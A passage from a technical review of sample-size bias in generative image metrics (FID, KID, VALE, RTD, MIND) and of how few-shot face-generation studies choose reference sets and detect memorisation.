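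| Images in each set | Measured FID | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.65 | 11.71 |
| 10,000 | 8.31 | 8.19 |
| 50,000 | 5.30 | 5.37 |
| Unlimited | – | 4.67 |

The line fits well but misses by up to 0.12, while repeated evaluations differed by only 0.04 to 0.06, so the true curve bends slightly. Extrapolating from the two smaller sets alone gives 4.97, and from the two larger ones, 4.55. The larger sets are more reliable, so roughly 4.5 to 4.7 seems a fair estimate. By that estimate, bias accounts for roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the 5.30 at 50,000 images and more than half of the score at 5,000.

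The check differs slightly from the procedure Chong and Forsyth recommend, because here the real set grows along with the generated one. They keep the real statistics fixed and generate a single pool of 50,000 images. From that pool they compute 15 FIDs at evenly spaced sizes of at least 5,000 images, then fit the line to those. In their tests, pools of 50,000 images predicted the FID at 100,000 very accurately.

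The limited number of real photographs also biases the distance. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used all 70,000 FFHQ photographs instead of 50,000 and kept the number of generated faces the same, FID fell from 5.30 to 5.14.

Extrapolation doesn't correct the bias for very small sets, because the 1/N rule holds only when N is well above the number of directions with substantial variance. In the idealised case with 2,048 directions, a perfect generator's covariance term is 169% of the total variance with 50 images and 156% with 100. A line through those two points gives 143% at 1/N = 0, but the correct value is zero.

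### How bias can reverse a ranking

Because K differs between generators, equal sample sizes don't guarantee the right ranking. Suppose generator A has a true FID of 5.0 and a K of 20,000, while B has a true FID of 4.6 and a K of 50,000. With 50,000 images each, A scores 5.4 and B scores 5.6, so the worse generator gets the better score. With 100,000 images each, A scores 5.2 and B scores 5.1, which is the right order. This is how the two copies of one GAN design could swap ranks in the earlier experiment by Chong and Forsyth. K may differ partly because, by the formula above, it grows with the variance of the generated embeddings.

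Kynkäänniemi and colleagues give the more common advice, which is to use the same number of images whenever generators are compared by FID. Chong and Forsyth conclude that generators should not be compared by FID even then, whatever the number. Recent measurements mostly support using a fixed number when samples are large. Chen and colleagues estimated the error in ordinary FID for seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. At 50,000 images, the error averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the seven generators. At 10,000 images, the average was 3.59 and the standard deviation 0.13.

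Given those figures, bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.2 between two good generators at 50,000 images, but it could easily explain the same gap at 10,000. But the seven generators were all strong and probably similar in variety, so a generator that has collapsed onto a few faces could have a very different K.

### Bias and variance

Bias is how far off a score is on average, and variance is how much it changes when the evaluator draws new images. FID has a large bias and a small variance, so it is easy to trust too much. With 5,000 images per set, StyleGAN2 scored 11.65, which was about 7 points too high, yet the standard deviation across ten evaluations was just 0.04. Error bars from repeated runs would have made the score look very precise without showing the bias.

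Spacing the generator's random inputs more evenly can slightly reduce the variance. When Chong and Forsyth did this for StyleGAN on FFHQ, the standard deviation of FID at 50,000 images fell from 0.041 to 0.035, while the average score stayed at 4.33.

### Newer estimators for smaller samples

Chen and colleagues propose two replacements for the usual calculation. VALE extends the extrapolation by cancelling further terms in the bias, such as the one proportional to 1/N², and gives noisier points less weight. Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD) roughly estimates the covariance from some of the images, then estimates the remaining corrections from separate batches. They used the RTD score on 300,000 images as the reference value for each generator. The table shows the average FID error across the seven generators.

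| Estimator | 10,000 images | 20,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | 3.59 | 1.72 | 0.63 |
| FID∞ | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| VALE, second order | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| RTD | 101.59 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Second-order VALE with 10,000 images is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000, which saves time when generation is slow. RTD has the best theoretical guarantee and the lowest error at 50,000 images, but it fails completely at 10,000. The reference score somewhat favours RTD, but RTD also had the lowest error at 50,000 when the researchers used FID∞ or ordinary FID scores on 300,000 images as the reference.

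None of these tests used fewer than 10,000 images, and any estimator is limited with far fewer. Chen and colleagues prove that a method needs at least d/(128ε²) images, where d is the number of values in each embedding, to guarantee an error of at most ε with a probability of at least two-thirds for all Gaussian embeddings with variances of at most 1. For an error of 0.1, that is 1,600 images when d is 2,048 and 400 when d is 512. The bound applies to the worst case and to small errors, so it doesn't rule out a rough estimate from fewer images.

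Berthet and colleagues avoid the covariance matrix with a score called the Monge Inception Distance (MIND). MIND projects all the embeddings onto a random direction, which leaves one number per image. It sorts the numbers for the real images and those for the generated images separately, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. It repeats this over 100 to 1,000 directions, averages the results, and multiplies by 3d to bring the values close to FID's scale. Some bias remains, since two finite samples of the same distribution never match exactly after sorting.

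In tests on ImageNet pictures at 64 × 64 pixels, MIND could reliably separate generated pictures from real ones with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. In another test, which ranked five checkpoints of one diffusion model using between ten and 10,000 images, a kernel distance and a version of FID computed along single directions did about as well as MIND. The main gain therefore seems to come from not estimating a full covariance matrix, rather than from anything specific to MIND. MIND works with any extractor, but these experiments didn't test it on generated faces.

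Bias also matters less when the true distances are large. Zhao, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Image Generation via Adaptation-Aware Kernel Modulation*, measured the FID from FFHQ to smaller sets of babies, people in sunglasses, faces in artworks, and animals. They state that the sets' limited size had a minimal effect. That is plausible for telling cats from people, but we can infer little from it about comparing two generators of similar human faces.

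### How KID removes the bias

The Kernel Inception Distance has an exact cure. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, who introduced it in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, estimate it from m real embeddings x and n generated embeddings y as

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

where k is the cubic similarity function. The condition i ≠ j does the work. It leaves out the similarity of each image to itself, which is higher than a typical similarity between two different images and would inflate the result. Every remaining entry compares two independently drawn images, so each sum gives the right answer on average at any sample size.

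The link with FD is clearest if k is the plain product x·y instead of the cubic function, because the kernel distance is then the squared distance between the two means, which is FD's mean term. For two samples of one distribution, including the self-comparisons adds exactly tr(Σ)(1/n + 1/m). This is the error in FD's mean term, and leaving out the self-comparisons removes it. FD's covariance term has no such fix, because a matrix square root isn't an average over pairs of images. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

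They also compared the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, which should have almost the same distribution. FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images, while KID was already close to zero with 2,000. FID also consistently ranked two distributions of 2,048-dimensional Gaussian data in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples.

Some software keeps the self-comparisons, so a kernel distance may be biased. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026), for instance, describes using the biased form as a training loss and the unbiased form for evaluation.

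An unbiased estimate such as KID can still be far off for any one sample of images. The appendix on KID in *Bi-fidelity Variational Auto-encoder for Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) shows that the error approaches a normal distribution for large samples and shrinks with the square root of the number of images. The noise is therefore about ten times as large with 100 images as with 10,000. KID can even be negative when the sets are very similar, because the true value is then near zero and unbiased estimates fall both above and below it.

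The plain-product version illustrates the trade-off between bias and variance. When two sets of ten images come from one distribution with a variance of 1 in each of 512 directions, the biased estimate is too high by 102 on average. The unbiased estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.6. That is much better, but the noise would still hide a real difference of 5 between two generators. Chong and Forsyth suggest that high variance is the likely reason KID never became widely used.

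### What better estimation leaves unchanged

Extrapolation and KID give better estimates of the distance between embeddings, but neither changes what the embeddings capture. If blurred eyes barely change a face's embedding, they will barely change an unbiased distance either. For example, reweighting StyleGAN2's faces lowered KID along with FID.

A better extractor does not remove the bias either. In ImageNet tests by Chen and colleagues, the ordinary Fréchet distance on 50,000 images was off by about 6.9 with DINOv2 and 0.23 with CLIP. The two extractors give distances on different scales, so these errors can't be compared directly.

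## What few-shot face studies show about scoring small subsets

Small image sets are hard to avoid when the subject is rare. In few-shot generation, developers adapt a generator trained on FFHQ, usually StyleGAN2, to another kind of face using about ten example images. Common targets are sketches, infants and people in sunglasses. The aim is to keep the variety the generator learned from FFHQ's 70,000 photographs and take only the new look from the ten examples. If developers just continue training on the ten images, the generator tends to reproduce them, so a useful score has to detect copying as well as bad pictures.

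### Three reference sets

Few-shot studies have compared generated faces with three kinds of reference set:

- **The training images.** Han, Ruan and Wang (2024), in *Few-shot Image Generation via Information Transfer from the Built Geodesic Surface*, compute FID against the same ten images that trained the generator.
- **A small held-out set.** Wadhawan and colleagues, who generate faces from written descriptions, use 200 photographs that they kept out of training.
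- **The full target dataset.** Zhao and colleagues adapt a generator with ten images, generate 5,000 and compare them with every image they have of the target. Zhao, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *AdAM*, the journal version of that work, list about 2,490 babies, 2,680 people in sunglasses and 1,330 faces from artworks.

The third approach goes back at least to *Image Generation From Small Datasets via Batch Statistics Adaptation* (Noguchi and Harada, 2019), which adapted generators with 25 images and computed FID between 10,000 generated images and 10,000 from the whole dataset to expose overfitting.

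### Why scoring against the training images rewards copying

Suppose a generator is trained on ten photographs of babies and outputs only exact copies of them, each equally often. The copies' embeddings have the same mean and covariance as those of the training images, so the FD is zero with any feature extractor. A second generator produces flawless images of new babies, as varied as real ones. Its embeddings vary far more than those of the ten photographs, so its FD is large.

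Zhao and colleagues found that the FID between 13 random FFHQ photographs and all 70,000 in the dataset averaged 196. A perfect generator of FFHQ faces would therefore score about 196 against 13 training photographs, while a model that copied those 13 photographs would score 0.

This makes some published scores look suspicious. Han and colleagues trained generators from scratch on ten FFHQ faces. Their method scored 130.9 and FastGAN scored 112.0, both far lower than real FFHQ photographs would score against so small a set. The two teams' FID code may differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap, so the generated faces seem to resemble the ten training photographs more closely than new faces would. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly blends elements of the training images and can't produce entirely new ones. On ten Modigliani portraits, plain StyleGAN2 had the best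 FID of six methods, though they describe its pictures as blurry and overfitted.

Switching to KID doesn't solve this problem, because its unbiased formula assumes that the generated images are independent of the reference set, and copies of the reference images aren't. With the plain product x·y as the similarity and many generated images, a perfect generator scores zero on average against ten training images. A generator that copies those ten images scores minus one tenth of their total variance, so it appears better than the perfect generator. Noguchi and Harada used the whole dataset for FID but measured their kernel distance against the training images, so that part of their evaluation also rewards copying.

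### Whether a larger reference set penalises copying

Robb, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that FID can favour an overfitted generator even when the reference set is large. They tested this on handwriting rather than faces. They adapted a generator of English characters to the Kannada script with ten images, and computed FID against the 2,000 Kannada characters from which the ten came. FID was 121 at the start, rose to 154 after training had processed 20,000 images, and fell to 93 after 180,000. By then the generator was largely reproducing its ten training characters. Those ten are only 0.5% of the reference set, so their presence there can't explain much of the fall.

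Robb and colleagues explain it by noting that the mean and covariance of ten random images are unbiased estimates of those of the full set, so a generator that memorises the ten has roughly the right statistics. This is only partly right, because although each entry in the covariance matrix is correct on average, ten images estimate the matrix as a whole very poorly. That is why 13 real FFHQ photographs scored 196. A generator that copies its training images can only beat generators that are even further from the target. In the Kannada test, the earlier versions presumably scored worse because their characters did not yet look much like Kannada.

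Results from Zhao and colleagues fit this reading. When they adapted an FFHQ generator to cats, simple fine-tuning overfitted to the ten training cats but still scored 64.7. A method called CDC, which preserves the differences between the original generator's faces, scored 176.2, and its cats kept human features such as caps and hairstyles. With babies, which are much closer to FFHQ, CDC did better, scoring 69.1 against 101.6 for simple fine-tuning. So scoring against a full reference set can penalise copying on faces, provided that the competing generators produce plausible examples of the target.

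The face experiments by Robb and colleagues have a different problem, a mismatched reference set. They adapted an FFHQ generator to about 30 CelebA photographs of one person, then computed FID against 10,000 CelebA photographs. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so nearly all of the 10,000 must show other people, and a generator that captured the one person perfectly would get a poor score. For one of the two people they tried, their method scored 78.9, worse than the older FreezeD's 75.3, although they judged their own faces more natural. The mismatch is a good reason to ignore these FIDs, but it is weak evidence about FID with a suitable reference set.

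### Whether 2,600 images are enough

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by drawing between 13 and 52,000 images from a target dataset and measuring their FID to all 70,000 FFHQ photographs. They repeated each measurement 100 times. One of the targets was FFHQ itself, for which the correct FID is zero.

| Images drawn from the target | FFHQ | LSUN Cat | LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
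| 13 | 196.3 | 370.2 | 358.5 |
| 130 | 83.4 | 283.7 | 301.9 |
| 1,300 | 15.3 | 209.7 | 251.0 |
| 2,600 | 7.0 | 199.9 | 243.6 |
| 5,200 | 3.3 | 195.3 | 240.1 |
| 13,000 | 1.2 | 192.8 | 238.2 |
| 70,000 | 0 | 191.3 | 237.2 |

They concluded that about 2,600 images give a reliable estimate. At that size, the score is 8.6 points too high for cats, 6.4 for bedrooms and 7.0 for faces. The error is only 4.5% of the distance to cats and 2.7% of the distance to bedrooms, but it is the entire score for faces. The covariance term accounts for 6.9 of the 7.0 points for faces.

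An error of 7 hardly matters for the purpose of the test, because images of babies and people in sunglasses scored 147 and 108 against FFHQ. But it could be a large part of a good generator's score against its own target.

The test also understates the error in a few-shot evaluation, where both the real and generated sets are limited. If baby faces varied as much as FFHQ faces, a perfect generator would score about 10 with 2,490 real and 5,000 generated images. This is roughly the sum of the errors for 2,600 and 5,200 images. With 1,330 faces from artworks, it would score about 19.

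AdAM, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, identifies the filters in the generator that matter most for the new target and limits how much training can change them. It scored 48.8 on babies, and the next-best method, DCL, scored 56.5. That gap is about as large as the error from using 2,600 reference images, and some of that error may not cancel when the two methods are compared. However, Zhao and colleagues also report KID on babies for six methods, and it ranks them in the same order as FID does, so the ranking probably isn't due to bias.

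### Two protocols on sketches and sunglasses

Sushko, Wang and Gall (2023), in *Smoothness Similarity Regularization for Few-Shot GAN Adaptation*, object to comparing 5,000 generated images with a much smaller real set, and instead generate only as many images as the real set contains. To measure the effect, they scored six methods both ways on a set of 290 sketches and a set of 2,683 photographs of people in sunglasses. The table also includes the scores from the 2023 paper by Zhao and colleagues, who generated 5,000 images as well.

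| Method | Sketches, equal sizes | Sketches, 5,000 generated | Sketches, Zhao and colleagues | Sunglasses, equal sizes | Sunglasses, 5,000 generated | Sunglasses, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning | 54.2 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 36.8 | 36.2 | 55.6 |
| FreezeD | 48.8 | 40.8 | 46.5 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 51.3 |
| CDC | 54.2 | 46.8 | 45.7 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 42.1 |
| RSSA | 61.4 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 36.3 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
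| AdAM | 56.3 | 47.8 | 36.4 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 28.0 |
| Sushko and colleagues' method | 45.2 | 39.9 | – | 27.5 | 27.0 | – |

Sushko and colleagues conclude that generating 5,000 images gives consistently lower scores but doesn't change the ranking. This holds on sketches, where the scores fall by 5.3 to 9.6 points and the order stays the same, although their own method's lead over FreezeD shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.9. It doesn't quite hold on sunglasses, where no score changes by more than 1.4 points, but CDC's rises and AdAM overtakes it.

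Generating more images seems the better choice, since it is an easy way to reduce the error from the generated set, and making the sets equally small doesn't cancel that error. But both protocols use the same 290 real sketches, so their agreement can't show that 290 are enough.

How each team trains the generators affects the scores far more than either protocol does. On sunglasses, simple fine-tuning scored 55.6 in one team's experiments and 36.2 in the other's, although both nominally used the same scoring. On sketches, AdAM leads the five methods in both teams' comparisons by about nine points in its developers' table, but comes fourth in the table by Sushko and colleagues.

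Part of the reason is probably that Sushko and colleagues evaluated each method at several points in training and kept the checkpoint with the best FID, which can come from before the method collapsed. They also reported results on the same validation images they used to choose the checkpoint, so the scores are somewhat inflated. Robb and colleagues fixed the length of training instead, because they found that choosing checkpoints by FID gave worse-looking pictures.

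Scores for the same method can differ even between two versions of one team's paper. FreezeD's FID on babies rose from 96.3 in the 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues to 110.9 in the 2023 version, and FreezeD fell behind simple fine-tuning. The 2023 paper gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for that FreezeD score over three runs. This is so small that it probably reflects only new samples from one trained generator, not the variation from retraining it.

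### The text-to-face test

Wadhawan and colleagues measured how sample size affects FID by scoring the same generator against different-sized subsets of its training data, 1,793 CelebA-HQ photographs with written descriptions. FID fell from 49.1 with 300 photographs to 27.8 with all 1,793, a drop of 43.3%. For a second generator, trained on less detailed descriptions, the drop was 29%.

They use this result to explain why their FID on 200 test photographs was 54.1, while the published score for an earlier dataset, SCU-Text2Face, was 45.6. This doesn't explain the difference by itself, because the earlier score also came from 200 test images. A more likely cause is that SCU-Text2Face uses tight crops that leave out features such as hair. Such pictures vary less, which could make them easier to generate and also reduce the bias.

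Two measures based on FaceNet embeddings, the Facial Semantic Distance described earlier and Facial Semantic Similarity, varied little in the same test, with standard deviations of about 1% of their averages. Facial Semantic Similarity averages the cosine similarity between each generated face and the photograph it is supposed to match. An average over matched pairs has the same expected value with 300 pairs as with 1,793, so the stability follows from the definition and is not evidence that a Fréchet distance on FaceNet embeddings would be stable.

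These measures are also of little use for most few-shot generators, which produce random faces with no particular photograph to match. And they would give a perfect score to a text-to-face generator that returned the target photographs.

### Measures of diversity and copying

Few-shot papers often report LPIPS beside FID as a measure of diversity, but two versions of it give very different scores to a generator that copies its training images. Han and colleagues average the LPIPS distance over pairs of generated images. If a generator copies ten training images equally often, nine out of ten pairs show two different images, so its score is 90% of the average distance between different training images. This may be why the overfitted StyleGAN2, which had the best FID on the Modigliani portraits, also had the highest LPIPS.

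Intra-LPIPS, which Zhao and colleagues use, avoids this. It assigns each of 5,000 generated images to the most similar of the ten training images, then averages the distances within each group. A model that only copies its training images scores zero. On images of babies, simple fine-tuning scored 0.517 and AdAM scored 0.590, with standard deviations across the groups of 0.04 and 0.03.

Intra-LPIPS increases with any difference between images, even one caused by damage. Sushko and colleagues adapted an FFHQ generator to anime faces using a loss term that preserves the original generator's smoothness. Increasing this term's weight from 5 to 125 raised intra-LPIPS from 0.57 to 0.64 but worsened FID from 97.3 to 131.3.

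A nearest-neighbour check tests directly for copying. The evaluator finds the training image closest to each generated face and inspects the pair. The distances should be compared with a baseline, such as the distances from real held-out faces to the same ten training images. If the generated faces are much closer than the held-out ones, the generator is probably copying. The result depends on the distance measure, since a pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss a mirrored or shifted copy. The check also does not measure quality, so a generator that produced only noise would pass it.

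Another common check is to move through the generator's latent space in small steps and look at the images it produces. Sudden jumps between training images suggest memorisation, but a smooth path doesn't rule it out. Noguchi and Harada found that when they retrained all of a generator's weights on 25 images, the generator faded between training images almost pixel by pixel.

Robb and colleagues also measure picture quality in two ways, by sharpness and by a face quality index designed for face recognition. The unadapted FFHQ generator scored higher on both than every adapted version. These measures can detect damage to the faces from adaptation, but not whether the generator has learned the new subject.

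### Recognition networks on sketches and infants

None of these few-shot studies computes a Fréchet distance on face-recognition embeddings, and their usual targets are hard for a face recogniser. It may separate infants poorly, sketches lack natural skin texture and colour, and sunglasses hide the eyes.

Evaluators can first check a recogniser on real images from the target domain. Two photographs of one infant should usually be closer together than photographs of two different infants, and the same should hold for drawings of known people.

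Recognition embeddings look more promising for the nearest-neighbour check, at least on photographs of adults, because they should match a copied face even if its lighting or expression has changed. They are less helpful when the target is a single person. Zhao and colleagues adapted a generator to one to ten photographs of Barack Obama, and left tests with face-recognition systems to future work. A recogniser could confirm that the results look like Obama, but it would match a new picture of him as well as a copy of a training photograph.
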